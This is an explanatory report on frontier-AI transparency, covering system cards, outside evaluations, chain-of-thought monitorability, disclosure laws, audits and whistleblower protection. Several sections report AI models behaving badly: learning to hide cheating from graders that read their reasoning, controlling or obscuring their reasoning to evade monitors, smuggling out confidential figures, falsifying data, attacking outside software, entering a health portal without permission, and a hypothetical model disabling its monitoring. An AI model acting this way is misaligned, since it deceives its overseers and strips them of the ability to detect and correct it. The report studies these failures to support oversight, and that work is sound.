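A total score is a rough guide to safety, because disclosing water use earns as much as naming the outsiders who tested a model for risks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that ten of the companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. The individual results are more useful. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI, Google and xAI scored zero for disclosing model information, which includes size and architecture. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three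 of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good result comes from memorised answers.

Google explained the late document for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the first release experimental, and OpenAI explained the missing one for GPT-4.1 by saying it was not a frontier model. Each company therefore decided for itself which releases needed a document. A late card leaves outsiders uninformed during a model's first weeks of use, but no accident is publicly known to have resulted from these delays.

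A system card can be published on time and still leave out a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on release day, 3 September, and a change log records later corrections. It contains many pages of test results, some unfavourable, but its section on data and training has one sentence about the data, which calls the datasets "diverse". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card had at least named three kinds of source: the public internet, partner companies, and users or human trainers.

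Cards also contain only what a company decides to report. DeepMind researchers have said the company held back papers that showed its models performing worse than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing the rules it wants its models to follow and the standing instructions it gives them. It also finds that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

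### How training can spoil a chain of thought

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often scores a model's attempts at a task. If the grader can read the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well.

Suppose a model cheats in all eight of its attempts at a programming task and admits it in four of the chains of thought. A grader that reads the chains of thought gives those four attempts a 0, but misses the cheating in the other four and gives them a 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so under the GRPO formula DeepSeek used for R1, each attempt with an admission gets an advantage of −1 and each silent attempt gets +1. Training then reduces the admissions but not the cheating. If the grader sees only the finished program and is fooled every time, all eight attempts get a 1, so their advantages are zero and training doesn't push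 the model to hide its cheating.

This changes what a reviewer can conclude from a clean chain of thought. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks and never mentions misbehaviour in tasks where it behaves well. If its chain of thought reveals 90 per cent of the misbehaviour, a task with a clean chain of thought has about a 1 per cent chance of involving misbehaviour. If training has reduced the share revealed to 20 per cent, the chance is about 8 per cent. The reviewer cannot tell these cases apart from a clean chain of thought alone, and so needs to know how the laboratory trained the model.

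OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought directly. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so while training GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller models. A new automated system found the error after the models were released. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in its analyses, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, saw an early draft of the disclosure. Its response, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI. Letting graders read the chains of thought had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed roughly constant during the affected training. The reviewer said this removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake had caused him.

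Much of the remaining doubt depended on the size of the training run, which OpenAI did not publish. An affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. In Redwood's hypothetical case, the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of those, and the grader punished it each time. The punished attempts would then be 0.0015 per cent of the total. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) If the training run contained ten trillion tokens, which Redwood thinks possible, that share would be 150 million tokens. If it contained 100 billion, the share would be 1.5 million.

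The larger amount would be more likely to teach the model to keep quiet. OpenAI knew the true scale but treated it as commercially sensitive. As a partial substitute, it reported that all but one of its experiments on this kind of training had involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had measured, but a model's rare remarks about its own bad intentions might change more quickly.

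OpenAI also answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to its post, so outside review improved the public record even without full disclosure.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake. According to Redwood, the company exposed chains of thought to graders in 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That is not necessarily worse than OpenAI's 1.5 per cent, because the effect also depends on how much the chains of thought changed the grades and how long training lasted. Redwood warns against concentrating only on this error. A model can also inherit misleading habits if its developer trains it on an earlier model's outputs, so a reviewer may need the earlier model's training history too.

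### Astra's reduced monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in 2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI measured monitorability by asking a second model, the monitor, to work out what Astra had done. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72.

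Astra generally scored lower than Sol both when the monitor read only the chain of thought and when it could see everything, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and sometimes none. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only its actions, but this was not always reassuring. In one test both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

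Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When asked to think about something other than the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug in its reasoning, then gave the correct answer.

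OpenAI stresses that it obtained most of the worrying results by telling Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, 53 per cent fewer than the 73 by Sol. But a monitor that reads chains of thought may miss more when those chains reveal less. If it caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious actions and only 60 per cent of Astra's, the real totals would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, with Astra's still 30 per cent lower.

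OpenAI is still investigating what caused the increase in control. It is "fairly confident" that it did not directly grade Astra's chains of thought to any significant degree, and "quite confident" that the increase does not come from a change in architecture. OpenAI's scanning system makes the first claim more credible than it would have been before the GPT-5.4 error. Outsiders can check neither claim, because OpenAI has not published the training records or formally confirmed the reports that Astra uses recurrent depth.

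Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals taking such designs further, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead the industry toward a shared standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well behaved, but the card does not give the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has crossed it.

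### The terms of outside testing

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read its chains of thought on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In up to half of Apollo's samples, depending on the setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Given the short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

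Apollo had to compare this awareness of testing with GPT-5.5's rather than Sol's, the more natural comparison, because it had no access to Sol's chains of thought. Withholding them clearly weakened the review.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before release and could read its raw reasoning. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. Customers can apply this result immediately by writing clearer instructions. The institute was unsure how much Astra's suspicion that the world was simulated had affected its behaviour. OpenAI published a summary of these findings in its own card, without stating how long the testing lasted.

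Wijk and colleagues negotiated wider access after the Hugging Face break-in. Two of them work for METR and the third is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis.

OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and agreed seven questions with them, one of which it had added. The review did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It used this right to cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues also could not run that model, though OpenAI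 told them that its own researchers no longer could either.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, so readers know roughly what is missing. That is rarely true of a company's own report. One commenter on a forum copy still objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate.

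At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected because an agent had used the message board where the attack was planned, and they substantially revised their report. If the review had stopped after the two days originally planned, it would have been much less reliable.

Even good access had limits. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked, apparently as experiments. Three people could not read so much text themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although some of the attacking agents had been running on Sol.

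METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators would also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Wijk and colleagues had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but could not search the training data or retrain a model.

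### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, while OpenAI's o3 behaved well on most of its tests. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

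A competitor has the skill to find faults in a model and little reason to hide them. It may also choose tests that its own models pass, because it built both the tests and the models. The two companies that tested each other's models avoided exact comparisons for reasons like this. They tested only models already on sale, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. Neither company had to reveal how it trained its models.

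That August Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tools. It said access for safety tests would continue. A laboratory can therefore restrict commercial use of its models without ending safety testing, if it can tell the two apart.

### Whether confidential access would be enough

Laboratories have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Rivals can use raw chains of thought to distil a model, criminals could misuse a version without safeguards, and training details could spread to every competitor. The 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received would have been valuable to a rival. Many were millions of tokens long, and if they averaged three million, they would total 3.9 billion tokens, about 13 times the earlier estimate for everything DeepSeek's accounts exchanged with Claude.

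These are mainly reasons not to publish the material, and most of them do not rule out showing it to a few people in a secure room. In the earlier example of a secret known to 20 employees, adding three reviewers would raise the yearly chance of a leak only from 18 to 21 per cent. A laboratory can run a model without safeguards on its own servers and record every request. It can also tell a reviewer the scale of its reinforcement learning and let her publish only whether the company's conclusion holds.

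A reviewer with confidential access to several laboratories would learn secrets from all of them, and one might later hire her and obtain what she knows about the others. Garden leave could reduce that risk, though it would make the job less attractive.

Confidentiality also does not make a reviewer independent. Unless a law requires an audit, the laboratory decides whom to invite, what to ask and whether to invite them again, so a reviewer who wants to return has a reason to soften her criticism. To be independent, she would need terms that let her publish an unfavourable conclusion, describe any gaps and say who imposed them. Wijk and colleagues obtained roughly these rights, but only for the questions they had agreed with OpenAI.

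### Weaker reviews and actual accidents

The cases of Apollo and Redwood show that withholding information makes reviews less conclusive, but it is much harder to show that it has led to an accident. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside reviewer who read the training transcripts in June might have raised the alarm. But OpenAI already had the transcripts and the attack still happened, so the failure may have had more to do with how closely anyone was looking than with what was withheld.

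The accidental grading is a clearer example of a problem that outsiders could not have found. Nobody can tell from a released model what its graders read during training, so the public had to wait for OpenAI to discover the mistake and admit it. The harm is still uncertain. Redwood estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the grading had taught the models to leave out signs of dangerous goals or similar problems.

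## Disclosure laws, audits and protection for whistleblowers

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during training. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws requiring laboratories to disclose some safety information. These laws deal mainly with risks and incidents, and none of the state laws clearly covers a training mistake like OpenAI's.

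The state laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

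| Law | Position in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January | 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators in some cases, under the code |

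### A failed test in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it from the definition of a critical safety incident. If a laboratory ran such a test before its own staff started using a model, and the model disabled its monitoring software in 30 of 1,000 runs, this would not be a critical safety incident under the bill.

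The result may still reach the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. But the developer writes the summary, and could reduce the 30 runs to a sentence about occasional problems with oversight. The public cannot obtain the summary through a records request. From January 2027 the office will report to the legislature every year, but only on incidents and in anonymized, aggregated form.

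If the laboratory releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to show that version to anyone. California's attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

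If the laboratory never releases the model, it does not have to publish anything about the test. The research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

### New York's power to ask for more

Under the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, the public cannot request the summary either. The summary goes to an office inside the state's financial regulator, and that office may pass it to other government bodies. SB 53 authorises such sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees.

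The more important difference is that New York's office can write rules that require further reporting or publication. Without a new law, it could, for example, make laboratories file the full results of failed tests. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help review their safety frameworks. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

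### An auditor who knows more than the state

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result.

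The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the laboratory may require the auditor to read those versions on site and may forbid notes and copies.

An auditor could therefore learn about all 30 failures. But the laboratory redacts the auditor's report before publishing it, and sends the state the same redacted version. No state body has an explicit right to the full report (DLA Piper, 2026), so a private company paid by the laboratory may know more than the regulator. The legislators seem to have expected the state to receive some full reports, since they exempted such reports from freedom-of-information requests.

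The auditor also checks whether the laboratory has complied with the law, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. Suppose the laboratory's framework allows internal use of any model that disables its monitor in fewer than 5 per cent of runs. The model in the example did so in 3 per cent, so an auditor could honestly report full compliance.

According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This worry is reasonable while auditors have no settled standard for a safe frontier model, but it applies less to checking whether a company followed its own framework. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators responded to concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications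 and adding protections for proprietary information.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither requires a laboratory to be audited. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 2027. A court may treat such an audit as relevant to a company's liability, but not as conclusive. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for independence and reporting.

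*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom asked state agencies in September for advice on compulsory verification and embedded auditors, and that on 18 November California published recommendations that include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. The recommendations are not binding.

Congress could also override much of what the states have done. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors has since published a summary under which more protective state laws would survive, so the section's effect is uncertain. Tam's *United States* noted in late November that none of the federal proposals had become law. Democrats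 will control both chambers from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to investigate AI companies. Congress could subpoena documents that the state laws let laboratories withhold.

### What Europe's regulator can see

The EU AI Act gives its regulator more access than any American state has. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

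The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, normally before release. That report should include the failed test if it is relevant to a systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in another way.

The AI Office can ask for more documents and can evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code, but it must keep trade secrets confidential. Under the code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. So the result of the failed test may go no further than the regulator in Europe or the auditor in Illinois.

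Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the Commission. The summary lists large public datasets and the internet domains that supplied the most text, but not individual works or the methods used to filter and mix the data. Under the Act, it is meant to be broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. It can help an author find out whether a developer used a particular website, but Buckmaster could not have learned from it whether his drafts had entered OpenAI's training data.

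The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

### Trade secrecy as an excuse

All these laws let the laboratory decide first what counts as a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that nobody should accept such claims at face value. They regard companies whose algorithms make important decisions as agents of the public. An agent can use secrecy to protect a real innovation or to hide bias, poor work or a choice that benefits only itself, and the two uses look the same from outside. The paper quotes the legal scholars Graves and Katyal, who observed that companies have learned to label embarrassing information a trade secret to stall calls for disclosure.

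Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with information that reveals little about how a system works, such as how often it makes each kind of error. If the pattern looks suspicious, the company would have to explain it or disclose more. Their proposal concerns systems that judge people, such as loan applicants, but the procedure could also work for a failed safety test. Suppose a laboratory reports that its model disabled the monitor in 2 of 1,000 runs, and an outside evaluator finds 40 in 1,000. A regulator could then require the laboratory to produce its full test records, without asking how it trained the model.

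In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal describes courts that refused to let defendants examine the software used to convict them, because the code was proprietary. She doubts that the state will solve the problem and puts more hope in measures inside companies, including whistleblower protection. The three state laws show that legislators have become more active, but the laws' redaction clauses still allow some of the secrecy she describes.

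One argument against forced disclosure is that a company has less reason to pay for research if it must hand over the results. A second is that a regulator's files give spies another target. Cofone and Strandburg accept that exposing trade secrets can reduce innovation, but add that it can also help others build on the work. The California Legislature gave security as its reason for keeping incident reports out of the public records.

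These drawbacks depend on what the law requires companies to disclose and to whom. A rival could save months with a training recipe, but it would learn little about building a model from the fact that another company's model failed 30 tests. The investment argument is therefore fairly strong against publishing methods but weak against publishing failure rates. The security argument is strongest for details that would help an attacker, such as the exact prompt that defeats a safeguard, and a regulator can read those without publishing them. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that disclosure should vary with the audience. Europe's law partly does this, and the Illinois law does it for the auditor but treats the state like the public.

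### Gag clauses and the right to warn

An employee who ran a failed test knows the result even if the lab redacts it, but whether she can tell anyone depends on her contract and the law.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Until then, outsiders could have mistaken former employees' silence for satisfaction. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said he had expected to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, which he said OpenAI had never carried out. The company removed the terms and released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

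The following month, in the open letter about non-public information on risks, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind asked companies for four commitments. Companies would not ban or punish criticism about risks. They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism. They would not retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when they speak out.

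SB 53 gives whistleblowers some protection. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and may not punish her for doing so. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover her legal fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates on her report and inform directors every quarter.

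But covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to find the failed test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

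SB 53 also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not those made to journalists or outside researchers. OpenAI suspected Korbak, Balesni and Wang of giving information to an outside safety researcher. SB 53 would not protect such a disclosure, even if the suspicion was right and their only motive was safety.

Illinois defines covered employees in the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous channel and monthly updates as improvements on California, but SB 53 already requires both. The Illinois law is weaker in one respect, since it lacks California's special rules on proof and legal fees. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law focused on whistleblowers and internal reporting, according to Tam.

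Companies use the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act to sue departing staff, but the act gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not clearly protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would also cover reports of some AI dangers.

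EU law comes closest to meeting the fourth request in the open letter. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and protects people who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But it only protects people who report breaches of the law, and each country applies it through its own courts.

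### Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI delayed telling Australia about access to an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The case is a useful test of the incident rules because an intrusion into a health system seems like the sort of event they should cover.

The American state laws probably would not require a developer to report a model that entered a health portal without permission and read private records. Unless a catastrophic risk has caused harm, they require a report only if someone obtains or alters a model's weights and a person is injured or killed, if the developer loses control of a model with the same result, or if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The health portal incident might meet none of these conditions, in which case the reporting deadlines of 15 days and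 72 hours would not apply.

Even if the intrusion qualified, in America the developer would have to report it to a state agency, which may pass the report to the federal government. The state laws do not require anyone to tell the owner of the affected system or a foreign government. The only partial exception is that the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Europe's rules cover harm more broadly, but reports under them go to European authorities.

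Data-breach laws fill only part of this gap. They usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The model's developer may be the only one that knows, because it has the model's logs. A rule for such cases would have to require developers to notify a system's owner within a set time of learning that their model had entered the system without permission. The notice would reveal almost nothing about how the developer trained the model, so trade secrecy would be a poor reason for delay.

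### The promises of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a failed test the same day rather than waiting for a quarterly summary. But the laboratory still controls the evaluator's access unless the contract says otherwise, and outsiders cannot enforce the promise.

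On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court or regulator can punish a company for breaking it. The President could criticise a company or withhold government contracts, but he could do that without the accord.

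A laboratory could make either promise enforceable by writing it into the safety framework that SB 53 requires. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, for example by claiming to have embedded evaluators when it has none. The company could still remove the promise later if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

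### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

Amodei also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. Suppose two laboratories agree that for a year neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so neither has much reason to keep it unless it can check that the other is complying. But a laboratory that let its rival inspect its code and training runs would reveal its trade secrets.

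Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check large training runs without this exposure.

1. Each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
2. The laboratory keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings.
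3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their fingerprints. The laboratory has to show that these match a permitted run, by repeating parts of the run on computers that both sides trust. The inspectors learn whether the run was permitted, but do not take away the weights or the method.

Random checks can be efficient. If a forbidden run uses a fraction f of the chips, inspecting n of them at random finds at least one with probability

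1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a laboratory used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, inspecting 300 chips would catch the run about 95 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that inspectors know about every chip. They cannot sample a hidden data centre, so they would also have to track chips from the factory onwards. That is difficult inside one country and harder between the United States and China. The chips also need a recording function that the laboratory cannot disable.

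Another method from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one party prove that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing its contents. In principle it could replace the trusted computers, but producing such a proof currently takes far more computing power than the calculation itself, which makes it impractical for a frontier training run.

Both methods check computing power, and a limit on computing power does not fully limit progress. If one laboratory has a secret training method with a compute multiplier of three, it can stay within 10²⁷ operations and train a model that its rival would need 3 × 10²⁷ operations to match. The rival cannot detect this from the fingerprints. The laboratories could tighten the limit every year to allow for better training methods, but they would have to guess how fast those methods were improving, since each keeps its own multipliers secret.

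An evaluator embedded in both laboratories could check some of what the chips cannot. She could read the experiment records and tell each side only whether the other had kept the agreement. This needs no new hardware and could start sooner than Shavit's scheme. But like any reviewer with access to several laboratories, she could later take one company's secrets to the other.
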